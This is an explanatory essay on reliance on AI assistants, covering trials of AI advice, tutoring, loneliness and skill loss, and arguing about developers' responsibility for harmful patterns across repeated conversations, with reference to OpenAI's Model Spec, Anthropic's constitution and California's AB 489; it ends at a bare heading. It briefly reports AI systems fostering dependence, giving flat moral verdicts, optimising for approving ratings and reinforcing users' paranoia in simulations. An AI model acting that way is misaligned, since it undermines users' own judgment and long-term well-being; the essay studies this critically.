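The advice was mostly safe. A filter checked each reply before participants saw it, and the researchers later judged that 0.09% of replies contained potentially harmful advice. But the advice did not make people detectably happier. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, and the two groups' well-being was about the same at the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was equally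 true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

One 20-minute conversation is a weak test of how much advice can improve well-being. Talking with a friend might not have made anyone happier three weeks later either, and the trial had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody. Some advice, such as to get a painful knee examined, can also be worth following even if it doesn't improve someone's mood.

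People may also say they followed advice when they did not. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested advice on a decision with real money at stake. Participants received advice from a language model or another person on how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how they divided the money. Giving to charity may depend on settled values more than choosing an exercise routine does, so the result doesn't refute the UK trial, but it is a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

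There is better evidence that people fail to notice bad answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports experiments in which the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Participants with access to AI were right about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants asked for less advice, followed it less and did better. But people sometimes look at the reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. Readers can find much more to object to in a bad argument than in a wrong fact about a film.

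### Skill and persistence after AI help

To find out whether people lose an ability, researchers have to take the assistant away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did this in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen half could ask GPT-5, which already had each answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

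| Experiment | Correct after AI help (%) | Correct without earlier AI help (%) | Skipped after AI help (%) | Skipped without earlier AI help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, second version | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left a stronger comparison group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

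How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who made different choices probably differed in other ways too. The 37 people who had AI available but reported not using it solved 89%, probably because they were already better at fractions or more determined. Those who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less determined, although the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start.

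All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. The results show that copying answers prepares people poorly for the next few problems. Liu and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up with daily use.

Studies of longer learning tasks reach different conclusions about how much to restrict AI help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it, while a version limited to tutoring did not lower exam scores. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern among 334 university students preparing for an exam with money at stake. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard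 deviations, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read on their own first. One possible reason for the difference is that students given a worksheet may only want to finish it, rather than to understand the material as they would when reading a textbook.

In therapy, practising a skill is much of the treatment. Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill argue in *Psychiatry's Blind Spot* that patients who let a chatbot analyse their feelings and plan their next steps skip the practice that would help them recover. If they are right, even good advice could hinder recovery, but this is a clinical argument that no trial yet supports.

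### Tutors that students could use but mostly didn't

The school trials of 2026 show that access to an assistant can be a misleading measure of its use. Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Students in randomly chosen grades practised maths on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with the AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but did not give answers. Maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI.

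Nearly all the students (96%) tried the tutor. But the median student sent it no message on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The tutor was free and the students were already at the keyboard, so making advice easy to get doesn't guarantee that people will ask for it. Asking still took effort, because a confused student has to work out what to ask, and this tutor would then make her do more work.

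A trial at the University of Maryland appeared to show that access to an AI tutor does harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. They randomly chose which instructors would add an AI tutor to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant.

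Yet only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor, as Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out, and about 40% of those users had just one session. If the whole effect came from using the tutor, the average user's grade must have fallen by

0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations.

That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%, in many cases after opening the tutor once. Bartanen rightly finds this implausible.

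Access might have lowered grades in some other way. Students may have taken the official tutor as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework, which the tutor's logs would not record. Instructors may have changed how they taught. Chance is also a serious possibility. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could shift the average. The trial is therefore weak evidence that relying on a tutor harms learning. Users were more likely than non-users in the same classrooms to say they asked their instructors fewer questions, but users and non-users may have differed in other ways.

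Other trials have found benefits when students engaged with the AI or instructors built it into the course. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, learnt as much from AI tutors as from human ones. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI tools designed by instructors helped students learn more, in a trial with 7,200 students. In a smaller Tennessee experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most encouraging results when students had AI help within a routine that required them to master each type of problem, though the gains were only marginally significant.

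### Heavy use and heavy users

Comparing heavy users of an assistant with light users doesn't reliably show whether it harms people, because the two groups differ in more than their use. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths site with an AI tutor that 6,000 Arizona middle schoolers could use. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who solved fewer. They may have learnt from the tutor or already been keener on maths.

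Studies of loneliness have linked heavier chatbot use to worse outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed by mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it.

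But the study didn't assign how much time people spent with ChatGPT, so these findings are correlations. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which strongly predicted how lonely they were at the end, but it could not adjust for events during the study. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. "Heavy" use was also modest. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Loneliness fell slightly across the groups over the four weeks, but everyone had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT was the reason.

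Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to lose access to AI for either two weeks or a single day. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than thirty assistants on participants' computers.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in that group also met others in person more often. Their working hours, mood and general well-being did not detectably change. When asked how their social life had changed, 41.5% described an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. About 8% said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought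 from AI. Asking a colleague a question also provides some social contact, and people who ask an assistant instead to save time may not notice that they are losing that contact.

Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the heaviest users gained most from stopping, which is some evidence against the idea that time spent with AI makes people lonely. However, they relied on people's own estimates of their daily use. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. Years of use may have made the assistant a bigger part of their routines, but account age was not randomly assigned, so early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

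The participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week and knew whether they had given it up, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to find. The experiment is still much better evidence than the correlation with heavy use, and it suggests that ordinary, practical use does a small amount of harm on average.

### Handing over judgment

Advice can also replace a person's judgment about what they value and how they want to treat others. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis led by Anthropic, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found severe potential for what they call disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. The rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

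In some of these conversations, Claude gave flat moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. In others it wrote whole personal messages on sensitive matters, which users appear to have sent word for word. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than others.

Those ratings show why approval in the moment is a poor measure of what someone would endorse on reflection. A person who has just received the perfect reply to an angry sister is likely to be pleased, but she may never have considered whether she wants an assistant to handle all her quarrels. The analysis has a similar limitation, because it assessed conversations rather than people. Having an assistant write one difficult letter is ordinary, and only a record of many conversations would show that someone no longer writes any of their own.

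Taking a break from the assistant can help show whether someone endorses the habit. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one group went without AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the experiment ended, that group reported using AI less than the other group did, and feeling more competent and more in control of their own choices. But the usage records that about half the participants shared showed no significant difference, and nearly 30% of participants had not answered the follow-up survey. The group that took the break may have wanted to use AI less without managing to.

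### Meals, homework and text messages

Suppose a woman with diabetes injects insulin at mealtimes and asks her assistant how much carbohydrate is on her plate. At three meals a day, she asks 1,095 questions a year, which would look alarming on a chart of her use. Her main risk is that a wrong estimate can lead to a dangerous dose. But unlike most people who ask for advice, she can test it by measuring her blood sugar afterwards, and so learn how far to trust the estimates.

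She may also get worse at estimating. Suppose she gets 70% of meals about right on her own and the assistant gets 90%. If she relies on it until her own rate falls to 50%, and it is unavailable for one meal in twenty, she still gets 88% right overall. She is better off with the assistant unless the meals she has to estimate alone tend to come when a mistake is hardest to correct, such as on a mountain walk without a phone signal. She would do well to make her own guess now and then before asking. Most people in her position would probably endorse relying on the assistant, since it takes over an endless chore they never chose.

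A student who consults the assistant before attempting each problem may ask far less often but have more to lose. The answers are probably right, but she may never learn to produce them herself. Fischer's students did well with unrestricted access, so asking first isn't necessarily a mistake. It depends on whether she asks for an explanation and then solves the problem, or just copies the solution. She can check whether she has learned the method by trying a similar problem the next day without help. If she only wants to pass a compulsory course and never use the subject again, she may not mind lacking the ability, but a 14-year-old is in a poor position to decide that she won't need fractions. Her learning can also matter to other people, such as a nursing student's future patients, who need her to be able to calculate a dose.

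The hardest case to judge is someone who checks every text message with an assistant before sending it. For an immigrant writing to a landlord in a new language, this may be no different from using a dictionary, and it may even teach him the language. But it can be a form of reassurance seeking for a man who fears that his friends are secretly annoyed with him. The assistant can correct his spelling, but his own guess about how his friends will take a joke deserves more trust because he knows them. He may also stop learning from the small misunderstandings that friends usually forgive.

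He could ask himself whether he would be comfortable telling his friends he does this, and whether he would mind if they did the same. If he would be embarrassed only because people look down on AI, his embarrassment is weak evidence that the habit is a problem. But if he thinks his friends would feel they had been talking to someone else, he probably doesn't endorse the habit.

### The ordinary case for relying on experts

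People rely on others for most of what they need to know, and they are better off for it, so the research on skill doesn't imply that every task handed to an assistant is a small loss. The woman with the mole can't learn dermatology before her appointment. When she accepts the dermatologist's judgment, she loses no skill, because she never knew how to diagnose moles, and she saves the years that medical training would take. Someone who insisted on personally checking the wiring, the drinking water and every prescription would have no time for anything else and would make more mistakes.

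Relying on experts works partly because other people have checked them. A patient can't judge a dermatologist's reasoning, but she knows that the dermatologist passed exams and holds a licence that can be revoked. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable licence, and it may answer a question it handles badly as fluently as one it handles well. This is a reason to want evidence of its accuracy in each field. Where there is good evidence that it is accurate, following its advice is no less reasonable than following a pharmacist's.

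Relying on an assistant is less like relying on an expert when people could do the task themselves. Professionals are expensive, so people mostly pay them for help with what they can't manage alone, not for replying to a friend's text or subtracting one-third from five-sixths. A nearly free assistant removes that limit, so people can now use it for tasks they would have done themselves, often adequately, and for questions they would have taken to a friend. In those cases they risk losing an ability or some company, and the answer may be only slightly better.

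## Who is responsible for a pattern across many conversations

A man has a dull headache one evening and asks his assistant what could be causing it. The assistant replies that tension is the most likely cause, lists the warning signs that would need urgent care, and suggests seeing a doctor if the headaches keep coming back. He has none of the warning signs and goes to bed. The headache returns the next evening and he asks again, and he ends up asking once an evening for forty evenings. A doctor who read any one of these exchanges would approve of the reply.

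A doctor who read all forty conversations would be worried. Someone with a headache on forty evenings should be examined, and this man has read that advice forty times without acting on it. If he takes a painkiller every evening for months, the painkillers may start to cause headaches themselves. Or a doctor may have already examined him and found nothing. In that case he may be stuck in the reassurance loop, and each calm answer may help keep him there.

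A *pattern across use* is a feature that shows up only when many conversations are considered together. Most tests of assistants can't find one. Wang scored a single reply to each worried post, and Weilnhammer and colleagues stopped after ten turns. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of developers' own safety tests, which tend to use short simulated conversations, although real ones can go on for days. They add that the filters companies run after release are designed to catch openly harmful replies and are poor at detecting gradual change.

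### The argument, step by step

The case for holding someone responsible for the forty messages, as well as for each reply, has four premises:

1. Some harms come from the sequence, even though every answer in it is sound.
2. The assistant or its developer can detect the sequence.
3. The assistant contributes to the harm.
4. The assistant or its developer can act at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, the assistant or its developer bears some responsibility for the sequence. This doesn't mean that they bear the largest share or are legally liable. The conclusion relies on the principle that anyone who contributes to a harm, can see it and could easily reduce it is partly responsible for it. Most people already apply this principle to each other, for example to a landlord who knows about a loose stair. Some philosophers doubt that software can be responsible for anything. If they are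 right, the assistant's share belongs to the developer who trained it.

### Whether good answers can add up to harm

Suppose the man asks on 40 evenings. Each answer brings him 5 units of relief that evening but makes him slightly worse at tolerating doubt, which makes every later evening 0.3 units worse. Scoring each answer only by the relief it brought would give a total of 200. But the first answer worsens 39 later evenings, the second worsens 38, and so on, for a total of 780 reductions of 0.3, or 234 units. He ends up 34 units worse off than if he had never asked. Nobody has measured the real numbers, and if each reduction were 0.2 instead, he would be better off for having asked.

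A critic could reply that the later answers were not sound, because a good answer to someone who has asked 39 times before should take that into account. This is a fair point about the word "sound", but it doesn't help the developer. Forty answers that are each correct for the message alone can still do harm. And if a sound answer must also be right for this man on this evening, the assistant gave him a series of poor answers, which makes its responsibility easier to establish.

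The evidence for the premise is weaker than the logic. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, and another played the chatbot. The more paranoid one side's message was, the more paranoid the other side's next message tended to be. But the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so many of the replies were already unsound. The clinical account of reassurance seeking is more relevant because the answers there can be entirely correct, but it relies mostly on therapists' observations.

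Even if the harm is real, the man chose to ask. He is an adult asking about his own headache, and nobody has to justify asking a question twice. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to respect people's right to make choices within their own lives, even choices that may harm them.

His choice should count for a lot, but on each of forty evenings he chose only to ask one question, and he may never have considered whether to spend forty evenings asking. If someone showed him the total and he wanted to carry on, the objection would be much stronger. The objection also covers only harm to himself. If an assistant instead helped him write forty polite, accurate letters to an ombudsman about one grievance against his bank, the caseworker who had to read them would not have agreed to that.

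### Who can see all forty messages

Whether anyone can detect the sequence depends on how the man sends his messages and on which records the developer keeps.

| How he sends the forty messages | What the model can read on the last evening | What the developer could find |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | All 40, if they fit | All 40 |
| A new conversation each time, with memory on | The latest one and whatever the memory kept | All 40 |
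| A new conversation each time, with memory off | The latest one | All 40, if it keeps them and links them to his account |
| Spread evenly over three assistants | 14 at most | 14 at most for each developer |
| A new conversation each time, without an account | The latest one | Perhaps forty unconnected visitors |

Researchers can detect a pattern across conversations when records link one person's sessions, as they did in White and Horvitz's search logs. Recent research on assistants, including Microsoft's study of Copilot and Anthropic's analysis of disempowerment, mostly examines conversations one at a time. Leaving conversations unlinked protects privacy, but it means researchers can't see when one person has asked about the same thing forty times.

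Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that it "has visibility into patterns across many interactions" that a single conversation may not reveal, and gives this as a reason for Claude to follow its more specific guidelines. Anthropic is describing what it learns from its users as a whole, not promising to notice when one of them is in trouble.

Privacy is a serious objection, because noticing the forty messages requires keeping a record of what a man fears about his own brain. Someone could steal that record, or a court could demand it. He may also have turned to an assistant because it didn't know him, like some of the mothers who left their Facebook groups. If people believe an assistant is counting their questions, they may stop asking the embarrassing ones, which can be among the most valuable.

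How much privacy he loses depends on who can read the record. His account could keep a count of similar questions in a memory that he can inspect and erase, and that no employee sees. Dohnány and colleagues suggest automated classifiers that screen for warning signs while preserving privacy. Neither option helps when he uses three assistants, and linking his records across three companies would be a large intrusion over a headache.

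So the premise is only sometimes true, and responsibility should depend on whether it is. If the man has turned memory off, his developer has a good reason for not knowing. A developer that keeps his history and uses it to personalise his answers, or to count him as a loyal customer, has no such excuse, because it could use the same record for his benefit.

### Whether he would have asked anyway

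Without an assistant, the man might have typed the same questions into a search engine. If he would have done so on 25 of the 40 evenings, the assistant accounts for 15 extra consultations, plus any effect, on the other 25 evenings, of reading a direct answer instead of a page of links.

The same subtraction applies to Aboujaoude's business traveller. He planned his trips compulsively before he had chatbots, so they can't be responsible for the hours he was already spending. They may be responsible for the six to nine hours he has added since, unless something else in his life changed too.

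The subtraction can also favour the assistant. If search results would have convinced the man that he had a brain tumour, he may be better off for having asked an assistant, even forty times. If he is, the third premise is false for him. The assistant may still have missed a chance to help, but that is usually a lesser fault than doing harm.

Anthropic's constitution lists the "counterfactual impact" of Claude's actions among the factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, with freely available information as an example. The same list includes how severe the harm is, whether the person consented and how vulnerable they are. So if someone could have looked the information up, the possible harm deserves less weight, but it still counts.

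The availability of other sources should not excuse everyone. Suppose three assistants would each have answered the man's questions. Each developer can truthfully say that the man would otherwise have used one of the other two assistants. If that fully excused each developer, nobody would be responsible for harm that the three services produce together.

### What it costs to act

An assistant that acts on a pattern will often be wrong about it. Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant about their health, and 2,000 of them keep seeking reassurance in a way that harms them. A detector finds 80% of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 98,000. It flags 1,600 people correctly and 2,940 by mistake, so nearly two-thirds of the people it flags don't have the problem.

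Acting on those flags does good overall only if the benefit to each person in a loop is more than about 1.8 times the harm to each person flagged by mistake. Adding a sentence that mentions the person has asked before would easily meet that condition, since a wrongly flagged person would lose a few seconds and perhaps be irritated. Refusing to answer might not, because one of the 2,940 people flagged by mistake could have a headache that has changed and need to hear tonight that he should go to hospital.

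A gentle response can still be paternalistic. The man asked about his head, but the assistant has started to talk about his behaviour. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

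But telling a user a fact about his own behavior is different from deciding for him. If the assistant mentions that this is his fortieth question about the headache and then answers it, he knows more and has lost nothing. If it gives him shorter answers to wean him off asking, it has made a decision about his life without telling him. The fourth premise is fairly secure for mentioning the pattern and doubtful for secretly shortening the answers. Whether mentioning the pattern would help him is an empirical question, and if it wouldn't, even a small drawback is reason enough not to do it.

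### The pharmacist

A customer buys a box of paracetamol from the same pharmacist every day. Each box holds 16 tablets of the standard strength, and an adult should take no more than eight a day. Any one sale is unremarkable, but after ten days the customer has bought 160 tablets and could safely have taken at most 80.

Most people would blame a pharmacist who sold this customer tablets ten times without asking a question, because the danger is in the total and the pharmacist supplied the tablets, recognises the customer and could ask in a moment. The customer may be buying for a large household, so the pharmacist should ask before refusing a sale, but that possibility doesn't excuse saying nothing.

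If a customer buys painkillers from ten different pharmacies, no pharmacist can notice the pattern, and none of them is to blame. Many health systems consider it worthwhile to link records between pharmacies for opioids but not for ordinary painkillers. It seems sensible to treat someone who uses several AI assistants the same way, and link records depending on how dangerous the pattern is. Repeated questions about a headache are more like buying paracetamol than buying opioids, so the case for linking them is weaker.

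The argument about assistants is weakest on where to set a limit. The pharmacist can read the safe daily dose on the box, but nobody knows how much reassurance is safe. Four questions in an evening might be harmless for one person and a bad sign for another, so a developer who wants to act has no established number to use.

### The friend

A woman asks a friend for the tenth time whether her colleagues secretly dislike her. The friend has given the same answer nine times, kindly and probably correctly. A good friend would eventually point out that the question keeps coming up and ask what is behind it. Few people would call that paternalistic, and many would think less of a friend who just repeated the answer.

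The friend has a standing that an assistant may lack. She has known the woman for years, and the woman can question her in turn. The friend also has needs of her own, so when she is tired of the subject she can say so. The woman then learns something about how her questions affect other people, without anybody diagnosing her. An assistant can't honestly say it is tired. The only reason it could give for changing its answer is that the change would be good for the woman, and people resent that kind of reason from a near-stranger.

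Still, Anthropic itself writes that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they get something of value and not because they feel compelled to. By that standard, an assistant that remembers nine earlier conversations should take them into account in the tenth.

### Two people, one message

At 2 a.m., two people ask an AI, "What are the survival rates for stage 2 lymphoma?" Each has sent twenty similar messages in the past week. One was diagnosed with the disease on Monday, while the other has health anxiety, a swollen gland and a normal blood test.

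A model that sees only the latest message has to treat everyone who sends it alike. Anthropic recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same words and look for the best response to all of them, which makes each reply more like a policy than an individual choice. For this message, suggesting that the person might be seeking reassurance would be cruel to everyone with the diagnosis. An accurate answer with a short question about why the person is asking would suit most of the 1,000.

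The history of twenty messages isn't enough to settle it either, because reading about lymphoma every night is reasonable in the week after a diagnosis. A developer who looked only at the count would flag both people, and might well do more harm to the patient than good to the other user. An assistant could tell them apart only if it had a record of the diagnosis, which is among the most sensitive facts it could store, so better judgment in this case means less privacy.

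A person's diagnosis may not determine what they need. Someone with cancer can get stuck checking repeatedly, which makes a terrible month worse, and someone with health anxiety can develop lymphoma. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a person who wants to explore a difficult diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, in which case Claude may need to find out gently what they want to know. Asking would also help the anxious person, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess which of the two it is talking to.

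### Continuity of care

Doctors' duties continue between appointments. A family doctor must keep records, read them before the next visit and follow up on test results. In the United States, a doctor who quits in the middle of a patient's treatment without reasonable notice can be liable for abandonment. Lawyers have similar duties, and one who has appeared in court for a client often needs the judge's permission to withdraw.

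These duties begin when the professional takes the person on. A doctor at a walk-in clinic, who may never see the patient again, owes good care during the visit and perhaps a letter to the patient's regular doctor. She is not expected to keep track of the patient's symptoms afterward.

An assistant without memory is like the walk-in clinic, except that the man may get the same "doctor" forty times and neither can refer to the last visit. Memory changes this. Someone who has connected their medical records to ChatGPT can reasonably expect it to connect tonight's headache with last night's. If it won't, the developer should make that plain, because a person who wrongly believes the assistant is keeping track may put off finding a doctor who would.

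An assistant can't be expected to take on a full duty of continuity, because it can't examine the man, order a scan or phone him when he stops writing. The professional duty that would transfer most easily is handing over a case. A page listing the forty evenings, with when each headache began and what he took for it, would help a doctor more than any of the forty answers.

### Dividing the responsibility

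Several parties contribute to the man's forty evenings of conversations, and one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. A developer that ignores the pattern is just as responsible even though a clinic also left him waiting.

A model can be expected to use the information available to it during a conversation. If all 40 messages are in one conversation, a model that answers the latest and ignores the other 39 has failed. If it has only the latest message, it has done its job by answering that message well.

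The developer decides which of these situations the model is in. It designs the memory, chooses what to keep in it and picks the measures of success. The man is an ideal user by the usual measures, with forty days of activity and perhaps forty approving ratings. Dohnány and colleagues call this kind of problem *proxy failure*, in which a system optimised for something easy to measure, such as a thumbs-up, drifts away from what its designers wanted, such as a person's long-term well-being. The high ratings in Anthropic's study of disempowerment are an example. The developer has the most control over whether the pattern is visible and whether it is mistaken for success, so the developer's share of the responsibility should usually be the largest after the user's own.

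Health and legal systems are responsible for the gap that the assistant fills. Faster tests would have cut short George Mallon's long discussion with ChatGPT about blood cancer. A legal aid office that turns away a tenant leaves her to work through forty drafts with a chatbot. Clinics and legal aid offices can shorten the wait, but they never see the conversations, so they can't notice who is suffering while they wait.

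A regulator can't see individual users either, but it can change companies' incentives. A developer that discourages compulsive use may lose those users to a rival that keeps answering, and a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. Dohnány and colleagues also propose a central place where users, teachers and therapists could report harm from chatbots, modelled on the British "yellow card" scheme for the side effects of medicines. This would depend on somebody recognising the harm, so it would probably collect reports of delusions sooner than reports of a man who asks about his headache every night.

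The user knows the most about the pattern, because only he knows which assistants he has asked, which doctors he has seen and what painkillers he has at home. If he turns off an assistant's memory so that it won't point out his habit, he takes on much of the responsibility, like a customer who visits ten pharmacies so that no pharmacist notices how much he buys. He takes on less if he can't easily stop, as in OCD, where the urge to ask is part of the illness.

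### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

Anthropic writes that Claude should not try to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which matches one of the tests of bad reliance given earlier. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't good for them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

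Anthropic also describes moralising and paternalism as disrespectful and tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

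The OpenAI passage most relevant to the forty messages is about regret, and its example is an angry email that the sender might wish they had not sent. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, the model can raise such considerations and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. That complaint seems fair for the angry email, since most people have regretted sending one and the harm is in a single message. The example gives little guidance on the man's fortieth question about a headache, when he may not have regretted asking any of them.

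A new section called "Consider context carefully" covers memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, describes its main rules, several of which bear on repeated questions:

- The model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". It has to weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated information or the wrong audience.
- It should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. By the same reasoning, one bad night should not mark someone as an anxious person.
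- It should separate what a user said from what it inferred, and it must not claim to have stored or forgotten something when it doesn't know.
- It should respect *contextual integrity*, meaning that information suited to one setting may not belong in another. If a user has told it that she is pregnant, a draft message to her colleagues must not reveal this.
- Preferences inferred from context never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank.

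Under these rules a model could mention the earlier headaches because that would benefit the man, but it should not mention them in an email he asks it to write to his manager. The ban on claiming to remember or forget things also protects him from thinking that something is keeping track when nothing is.

Under the last rule, if he writes "just answer, and don't comment on how often I ask", an inference that he would be happier asking less can't override that instruction. Anthropic similarly lets a user who only wants to vent tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk. Both companies therefore let a user caught in the loop turn off one of the more obvious responses to it. This respects the user's choice, but it also leaves the most control with the users who are least able to stop.

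Neither company's guidance on reliance or memory specifies when repetition should change an answer. The guidance covers how the model should treat a person and what it should do with context it already has. The company makes more important decisions earlier, when it chooses whether the memory keeps a record of repeated questions and whether a user who returns every night counts as a success. A document about the model's behaviour is unlikely to contain commitments about either decision.

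*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Most tests use short conversations, so the companies are less likely to find a failure that takes forty evenings to appear.

### What the law requires

California has one of the more specific laws about AI health advice. The governor approved California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), known as AB 489, on 11 October 2025. It extends rules against claiming to be a doctor, nurse or therapist without the training and certification, which California has been adding since 1980, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). Those rules explicitly covered only people and corporations that misrepresented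 themselves as medical providers.

California's AB 489 applies to companies that develop or deploy AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) describes a ban on terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply a health care licence, either in a product's advertising or in how it functions. Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms by* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the law aims to protect consumers from misleading claims in AI-generated health advice, reports and assessments.

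AB 489 is about titles, and a regulator can check for a false title on a single screen. A chatbot that introduced itself to the man as "Dr Harris, neurologist" would probably break the law with its first message, but an assistant that never pretends to hold a licence could answer him every night for ten years without breaking it. The law is indirectly connected to repeated use, because people expect a licensed professional to keep records and notice when they come back. Banning false titles prevents a false promise of that continuity, but it doesn't require anyone to provide it.

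Medical-device rules don't fill the gap because, as Dohnány and colleagues point out, companies don't market general-purpose chatbots as medical products. The EU's AI Act, in their summary, requires evaluations, adversarial testing and serious-incident tracking for general-purpose systems, and ways for users to know that they are talking to an AI. A developer could do all of this and still miss the man with the headache, because none of his forty evenings looks like an incident.

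Lawsuits, like the two against OpenAI described earlier, also tend to focus on particular advice. A lawyer can show a judge a dangerous reply and ask a doctor what was wrong with it. But if the man with the headache sued, a doctor would defend each of the forty replies he received.

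## Putting some friction back

When asking takes almost no money or effort, people ask some questions that do more harm than good, and one remedy is to make asking slightly harder again. *Deliberate friction* is effort, delay or interruption that someone adds on purpose so that people ask less, or think before they ask, but can still get the answer. For example, an assistant could wait two minutes before discussing the same mole for the fifth time in an evening.

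A refusal is different, because the woman gets no answer however long she waits. A warning gives her information and takes only as long as she spends reading it. Obstruction can also be accidental. Zeckhauser (2020), in *Strategic sorting*, gives the example of a medical office's phone menu, which isn't meant to put callers off and may save more in staff costs than the callers' lost time is worth. A fee also raises the consultation cost, but it is a price rather than friction, because somebody receives it, while nobody gains the two minutes she spends waiting.

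### When added cost helps

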